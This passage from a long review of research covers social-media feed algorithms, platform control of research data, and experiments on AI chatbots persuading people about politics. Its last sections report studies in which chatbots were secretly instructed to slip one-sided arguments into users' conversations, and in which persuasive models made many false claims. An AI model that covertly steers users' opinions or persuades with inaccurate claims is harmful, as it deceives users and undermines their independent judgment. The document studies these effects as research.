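| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 0.083 (p = 0.026) | 0.000 (p = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 (p = 0.007) | 0.007 (p = 0.773) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (p = 0.824) | 0.002 (p = 0.883) |
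| Engagement with X | 0.140 (p = 0.014) | −0.055 (p = 0.081) |

Among people switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shifts seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the groups were too small to be sure. Switching had no measurable effect on people's attachment to their party or hostility to the other one.

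Gauthier and colleagues begin their explanation with the posts the algorithm displayed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts from political activists and a smaller share from news organisations, 11.3% compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous year, but an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

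People who saw these posts began to follow some of the accounts behind them, especially conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the new accounts would keep appearing there after the algorithm was turned off. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. People who were switched away from the algorithm kept following the accounts they already followed. If Facebook users had built up their lists of pages and groups in the same way over many years, turning off the algorithm in 2020 would have been too late to undo its influence.

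### Does the explanation hold up?

The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is probably not due to chance. One significant result and one non-significant one don't by themselves show that two effects differ, but here there is more direct evidence. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects on overall political views should add up to zero. They add up to 0.141 SD, with a standard error of roughly 0.05, which would be unlikely by chance. A shortage of participants doesn't explain the non-significant result for switching off either, since that half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

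But the two halves involved different people. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, better educated, more often white and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting can't adjust for traits nobody measured. Someone who turns off an algorithm may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when it comes back. Perhaps the algorithm would never have affected the other 76%, in which case switching it off would have nothing to reverse.

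Many participants who had chosen the chronological feed had presumably tried the default algorithmic feed first. The paper's abstract refers to the effects of "initial exposure" to the algorithm, but these participants were probably returning to a feed they had already rejected.

Following new accounts probably doesn't explain the whole asymmetry either. Among participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed any conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that nearly nine in ten of the people switched to the algorithm followed no conservative account. Any shift in their opinions must have come from posts that the algorithm inserted directly, and those posts would disappear when it was switched off. Their views would then either drift back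 or last for a while without reinforcement, and the second possibility would explain the asymmetry without new follows.

No participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back, so the experiment could not show how long the effect lasts in the same people. Nature's press release, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026), nevertheless states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment, then returning everyone to the chronological feed and surveying them again some weeks later. Assigning new users a feed at random when they open an account would be a better test, though only X could easily do that.

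Several of the p-values are around 0.02, which is weak support for any single result when a study tests many outcomes. A strict correction for the seven composite outcomes in the switch-on experiment would require p-values below about 0.007, and the results on policy priorities and Trump would fail. To address this, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index, and its p-value of 0.004 would pass. The evidence that switching to the algorithm moved these users' opinions to the right in 2023 is therefore fairly good, but the evidence on which opinions moved, and by how much, is much weaker. The plausible range for the effect on the index is 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

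### Moving hostile posts up and down

Neither the Meta experiment nor the one by Gauthier and colleagues could isolate the effect of a particular kind of post, because switching feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to do this, also without X's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed and sent it to a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed.

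In the summer of 2024, with a presidential election approaching, the researchers ran two randomised experiments on a total of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds of the treatment groups for a week:

- In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%.
- In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

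Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made the ratings 2.11 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to three years or more of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. Surveys placed inside the feed showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the end of the study.

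Each of the two main results is barely statistically significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. Together they are more convincing, because the experiments used separate groups of people and both effects went in the predicted direction. If hostile posts had no effect, a combined result this strong would occur about three times in a thousand. The sizes of the effects are less certain. A 91% cut should do more than a 23% increase, yet the two estimates are almost equal, and each plausible range runs from nearly zero to more than four degrees. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted a month. The researchers also excluded people who saw hardly any politics on X, so the effect on the average user would probably be smaller.

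This is good evidence that what a feed contains can change how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Piccardi and colleagues suspect it does, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts and platforms promote what engages people. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which weakens the argument. And when Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed, they found no difference in affective polarization.

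### What survives of the 2023 result

The central result on attitudes has held up. When people who have used an algorithmic feed for years switch to a chronological one for a few months, their politics do not noticeably change. Gauthier and colleagues found the same on another platform, three years later and without the company's involvement. Laws that force platforms to offer a chronological feed may have other merits, but there is little reason to expect them to reduce hostility between parties within a few months.

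The finding that the algorithm protects users from untrustworthy sources has held up less well. It was probably true of Facebook in late 2020, but the usual algorithm's advantage was probably smaller than 40.9%, and the figure is weak evidence about Facebook today. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes later changes that made news in general harder to see. Even the effect on engagement may vary over time. In a simulation based on who had retweeted whom, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of months, the opposite of what happened in both field experiments. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a commentary on the work of Piccardi and colleagues by Joshua Tucker,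 who co-led the project with Meta, and Jenny Allen. They warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings, even when the platform cooperated.

The 2023 experiment never supported the broader claim that feed algorithms have no effect on politics, because every participant had already been exposed to the algorithm. The original result has therefore been narrowed rather than reversed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also considers the X and Meta findings complementary. The positive evidence against the broader claim is still thin, resting mainly on 1,206 people who had chosen an unusual setting on one platform in one summer. It calls for as much caution as the Facebook result did in 2023.

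## Who controls the data, and has that affected the findings?

Outsiders still can't tell how much Facebook's emergency changes affected the 2020 feed experiment, because only Meta has the records. Much of the research on social media has the same problem, because the companies that could lose money from a finding of harm also decide who can look for one. There is much better evidence that these companies influence which studies get done than that they distort the results.

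### How outsiders got data

In the mid-2010s most platforms ran application programming interfaces (APIs), which let researchers' software request posts and account details in bulk. Companies began restricting this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, 2025). Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023. It told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

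Even when APIs were open, they showed researchers what people posted and shared but very little of what people saw. The terms of use also usually required researchers to delete any post the company had removed, so a study of hate speech would miss the posts that moderators had taken down.

CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, let journalists and academics track public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) quotes critics who complained that the replacement did less and was open to fewer people. Researchers can also "scrape" public pages with automated tools, but they risk being sued. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech.

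Facebook also gave academics ready-made data, through a programme called Social Science One, on how many people had viewed, clicked and shared each link that users had posted publicly at least 100 times. Academics waited almost two years for the data and had been using it for another two when Facebook admitted, in September 2021, that the US figures covered only about half of its users there. The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) that these were the users who had engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings. Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, had found the error by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had just published.

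The error made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected figures in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. False news's share of clicks fell from 10% to 7%, because the missing users had clicked on it much less. Both figures were far above the 2.5% that the researchers found in a representative sample of web users. Most of that gap came from Facebook's rule of including only links with at least 100 public shares, since people are more likely to share false stories publicly. That rule, which Facebook had disclosed from the start, biased the results more than the hidden error did.

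### The emotional-contagion experiment

In a joint study with a company, academics can change the product for some users and compare them with others, which no dataset allows. In the most notorious example, for a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotionally positive posts from the feeds of one random group of users and some of the negative posts from the feeds of another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts and more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect was about 0.02 SD, or one word in a thousand. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood, since people may write less cheerfully out of tact when their friends seem unhappy.

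The effect was tiny, but many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The researchers had treated acceptance of the site's terms as consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal, PNAS, published an expression of concern about informed consent, though it accepted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research.

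Facebook's defenders replied that the company changed its feed all the time for commercial reasons, and that users would have been no better off if it had kept the results secret. That is a fair point, and it suggests the outcry gave companies a reason to stop publishing experiments rather than to stop running them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues want journals to require independent ethical approval for company experiments, partly because academics can't replicate a study their own universities would forbid.

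### Independence by permission

Meta's 2020 election project, which produced the feed and deactivation experiments, had stricter rules. Participants gave explicit consent. Other rules appear in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) and in Facebook's announcement of the project (2020):

- The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds.
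- Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the papers.
- Meta covered the costs of the research, but the academics took no money from it.
- The team registered its hypotheses and methods before the studies began.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, spent more than 500 hours observing its meetings and conducted 41 interviews with the Meta researchers and the academic team. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but said the project was not a model for future collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

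Meta's employees handled the raw data, while the academics checked code and watched analyses on shared screens. Meta also refused to let the academics invent new features to test, so they could only test changes such as a chronological feed. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, since another team in the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

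Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those papers first. The first headlines were therefore mostly about how little Facebook had changed people's politics. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

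Registering the research in advance did less than Facebook had promised. In 2020 the company said registration would let people check that the team "didn't hide any of the results". But people can't tell from a registered plan whether the company changed its product halfway through, as it did with its emergency measures.

Wagner, however, thinks that the academics could not have done this work without Meta. The same is true of the 2010 voting experiment, which found an effect of 0.39 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, a simple experiment would need about 250,000 people in each group. Researchers have since found ways to run smaller experiments without a company's help, such as paying people to switch feeds or altering what they see with a browser extension. But a browser extension can't alter what people see in a phone app, and no outsider can analyse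 the feeds of every American user.

### Do ties to industry change the results?

There is good evidence from other fields that researchers' ties to industry affect their findings. Scientists with tobacco funding, for example, were less likely than others to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. In social media research, studies have measured how common these ties are, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on results.

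*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of papers with industry ties. The researchers took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors with ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie if an author had worked for one of the companies, taken its money or collaborated with its employees within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

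A single author's tie is enough to count a paper, and only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, so these figures don't mean that companies control half the field. The most common tie was collaboration, which could include work with a Microsoft researcher on an unrelated subject. But public records miss many ties. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, it found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The team also estimated that about 80% of papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, but that figure is less reliable because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to let journals name them.

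The team compared topics but did not test whether papers with industry ties found less harm. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which tests how users respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how the structure of platforms affects what spreads. Research on mental health and on political behaviour had about the average share of ties. This is some evidence that industry influences which questions researchers ask, but companies may instead support people who were already interested in users' mistakes. Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the others, perhaps because their authors had better data.

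Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues come closest to alleging distorted results when they compare the statistical standards of two studies. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. When the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. Yet an internal Meta study of benefits to wellbeing had accepted any p-value below 0.1. This inconsistency is weak evidence of distortion, because different people ran the two studies, adjusting is good practice when testing many outcomes, and the deactivation paper reported the result, so readers could judge it for themselves.

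A better test is whether researchers who didn't need the company's help get the same results as the Meta project, and so far they mostly have. Gauthier and colleagues did when they turned off X's algorithm, and the 2018 experiment on leaving Facebook had the same result, at least for affective polarization. But the Meta project never tested the effect of turning an algorithm on, which did shift opinions on X. Meta wasn't necessarily to blame, since nearly all Facebook users already had the algorithmic feed.

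### What the companies found for themselves

Companies also run studies they don't publish. Some became public through lawsuits and others through leaks, most famously from former Facebook employee Frances Haugen in 2021. According to press reports collected by Hendrix and Barrett, Facebook's researchers had identified ways to reduce the spread of polarizing posts and conspiracy theories, and executives often declined to use them. An internal team also concluded that the company had failed to stop the movement to overturn the 2020 election from organising on its platform.

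Hendrix and Barrett find these documents far more compelling than the 2020 experiments. The documents are better evidence of the company's conduct, because employees had little reason to invent embarrassing facts in private. But the experiments measured how much Facebook changed its users' opinions, and the documents provide less evidence of that.

Another internal study found that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. The posts may have caused the problems, or teenagers who already disliked their bodies may have lingered on such posts, leading the algorithm to show them more. Even in the second case, Meta's software was showing a vulnerable group material that could make their problems worse. Four outside teams are due to study teenagers' wellbeing with data from Meta, but the terms forbid them to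 ask which posts the teenagers saw, so they can't test either explanation.

The lawsuits revealed an unpublished 2020 Meta experiment in which people felt better after a week away from Facebook. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ended the research and internally dismissed the findings as a product of negative media coverage. Sceptics raise much the same objection to published experiments, and it is a reasonable caveat but a poor reason to withhold a result. The joint election project produced a similar result, which its rules did not allow Meta to withhold. In 2025 the project's academics reported that six weeks away from Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations compared with a single week away.

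Leaked studies are a biased sample too. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers look for evidence of harm, so nobody outside the companies knows how many internal studies found none. The companies may also have avoided learning about harm. Four Meta employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children using its virtual-reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, the lack of an incriminating study is only weak evidence that a product is safe.

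### Europe's right of access

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to data, so that they no longer depend on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. For internal data, they must first convince a national regulator that they meet seven conditions, which the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, summarises in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. For example, they must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to children or elections.

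The process for requesting internal data opened in October 2025 and has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, and the Irish regulator rejected the application the following February for failing five of the seven conditions, even though two team members had taken part in a pilot of the scheme (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). The right to access public data has had more effect, and the Commission has fined X for failing to comply with it.

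On 31 August 2026 the Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under them. The Act has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, since it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers will then be able to request internal data on ChatGPT, but it is unclear how much of the service they can ask about. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users, although most people use it mainly to chat. They think ordinary chat might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was not covered at the time.

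Even under a generous reading, Article 40 would let researchers obtain data but not run experiments on a company's users. Applicants must also show that they need the data they request and comply with privacy law, which will be difficult when the data is people's private conversations.

### Who can see conversations with AI?

Outsiders can see less of how people use chatbots than they could ever see of how people used social media. Most Twitter posts were public, so researchers could still scrape them when the API closed, while chatbot conversations are private unless the user shares them. Anyone can send test questions to ChatGPT or Claude and study the replies, but this doesn't show what real users ask, how long they stay or how they change over months.

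The public depends mainly on AI companies' own reports to learn how people use chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI models to sort large samples of conversations into categories, and publish the totals without releasing the conversations. This protects users' privacy, and the samples are far larger than any outsider could collect. But outsiders can't check the sorting, which matters most for rare problems. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two-thirds of those cases would be mistakes. It could also have missed most of the real cases.

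Independent researchers have collected conversations by asking users for them. *WildChat* (2024) gathered about a million by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Other researchers ask people to download and donate their chat histories, and some trials, including one by OpenAI and MIT, have recruited participants who agreed to have their conversations analysed. These methods all depend on volunteers, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night is probably less willing than most to share the transcripts, so such studies could easily miss the users who worry people most.

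Companies could reduce this problem without releasing anyone's conversations. They could let independent researchers run their own sorting software on a random sample inside the company's systems, and publish how often the results differed from those of the company's software. Someone would still have to read some conversations to measure the error rate, and the company would need users' permission for that.

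## Do AI persuasion experiments predict what happens in ordinary use?

Outsiders can't see most people's conversations with chatbots, but they can pay people to have new ones. Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments of this kind. Participants give their opinion on a political issue, talk to a chatbot that has instructions to change their mind, and give their opinion again. The results show how much such a conversation affects people who have one. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have one:

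average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed

Nearly everyone asked to discuss a political issue with a chatbot in a survey experiment does so, because the researchers pay them. In ordinary use, the share of people who have such conversations may be tiny, because people mostly ask chatbots about other things.

### Large effects in paid conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest set of experiments, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models at the time, moved people 10.5 points towards the side it argued for, compared with a control group. A 200-word message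 it wrote moved people 6.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, participants retained 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

Much of a ten-point shift could come from people who stayed on the same side, moving from 20 to 30 or from 70 to 80, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so the kind of targeting Cambridge Analytica advertised looks like a minor part of the risk. Training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to build a model. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, ahead of telling stories or appealing to people's moral values.

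The models that made the most factual claims also tended to make more false ones. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones. In an experiment that supports this explanation, a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and not what persuades people.

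The other major study, by Lin and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* the same month and covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises its results. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved their preferences by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved more than supporters did. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where most voters probably had less settled opinions. In all three countries,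 chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

Vargiu and Nai conclude that AI persuasion operates on a different scale from political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But that estimate comes from real campaigns, in which people could ignore the message, whereas the participants in Lin and colleagues' study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, had agreed to pay attention. In the published reviews, one referee warned that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than distracted or cynical voters in a real campaign. Another noted that a committed supporter whose rating moves from 100 to 98 has not conceded much.

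### Is AI more persuasive than people?

Studies that compare AI with human persuaders seem to contradict one another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found an average difference of 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI beat every group of people tested. Participants had text conversations about British policy issues with either an AI model or a person, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a non-political conversation.

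| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

The second-last row explains much of the contradiction. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis, participants read a single message, so the AI could not benefit from replying quickly. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or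 GPT-3.5, which are much older and weaker models.

The human competition was different too. Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared chatbots with videos of people, including real campaign advertisements. Someone speaking in a video doesn't have to type. AI is quite possibly no more persuasive than people when both write a short message, or when the person appears in a good video, but much more persuasive in a typed conversation. The 2026 experiments did not test whether AI could beat canvassers at their usual work of talking to people in person.

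The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

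### Paying for exposure

Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in *Science* that getting people to have long political conversations with AI outside a survey was a "critical bottleneck". Chen and colleagues had tried to estimate what this would cost a campaign. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points after five weeks.

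The researchers then bought $199.74 of advertisements on Meta's platforms, inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting supporter, as the five-point effect implies, each supporter costs $74. Recruiting people through a paid survey site brought this down to $48. The researchers estimated a cost of $100 per supporter for video advertisements on YouTube.

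Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements in these figures because Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of it. They acknowledged that this could overstate the chatbot's effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per supporter. If both methods lost the same proportion of their effect, chatbots would cost roughly 50 to 75 times as much as advertisements, because showing someone a video costs about five cents. That ratio is probably too high, since someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is likely to pay more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how much of each effect survives outside a survey, which the study did not measure.

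Few people accepted the invitation. Even when the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot two or more messages.

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because it already has users. But if it wanted to influence them without their noticing, it would have to work its message into conversations about other things.

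### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. They could also bring over their preferences from the AI they normally used. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

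- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing opinion on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one open conversation in which a chatbot tried to change their mind about UBI.

The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to add one or two sentences for or against UBI when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation. They chose UBI because it comes up naturally in many everyday conversations and few Americans have firm opinions about it. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

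Even so, only a third of the first group had come across the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to everyone's home screen, and that share had risen to 60% by the end of the study.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is roughly 1 point for hidden persuasion and 12 for the open conversation, which makes the open conversation about as effective as those in earlier survey experiments. In a referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

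The smaller result is only just distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. For the imaginary referendum, the range is −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out anything close to the 21-point effect of an open conversation, but not a shift of three points, which would decide many elections.

### Why was the effect so small?

Velez and colleagues' first explanation is that persuasive conversations rarely occur naturally. This can be only part of the answer, as they recognise later in the paper. If 60% of the group encountered the topic and responded as they would to an open conversation, the average effect would be 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD, which is more than six times the actual effect.

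The chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing its assigned side, but a stricter measure, which counts people as exposed only if they saw the intended argument at least once, gives a similar answer. The instructions raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the argument reached, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Rare exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and weaker content cut it by a further factor of five.

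One reason for the weakness is that the mentions were short. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical hidden-persuasion conversation and 212 in a typical open one. Also, participants in the open conversations were talking about UBI, while those in the hidden-persuasion conversations were trying to do something else.

Fading probably contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but some participants had last encountered the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. In an earlier trial on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot that secretly argued social media is beneficial. This moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with a chatbot that gave a balanced account, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation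 about UBI faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.21 SD after three weeks. That is still three times the effect of the hidden argument on those it reached, down from five times. The researchers had planned to survey everyone again a month later, which would have shown how quickly the effect of the open conversation faded, but they cancelled the survey because the main effect was so small.

The early trial also shows that a chatbot can hide its purpose and still change people's minds if they are already discussing the subject.

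It is less clear whether more exposure would have increased the effect. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect on opinions was no larger in the group with more conversations. They take this as a sign that the message itself was weak. However, if every persuasive conversation shifted opinions by the same amount, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

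### How far does the result apply?

The experiment covered one issue on one custom-built service, and the researchers paid people to use it. Some of these features probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Many people have firmer opinions on abortion or immigration than on UBI. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. Without the payments and suggested topics, exposure would probably have been even lower.

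Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately restrained the chatbot's instructions, whereas a less cautious company could make its chatbot argue at greater length or slant its answers on many subjects at once. The default model, DeepSeek V3.2, was less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 5 in a separate test with open conversations, where DeepSeek moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude moved them by 0.82. Only 28% of participants ever switched to Claude. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters enrolled, and those who took part were more politically engaged than the average voter.

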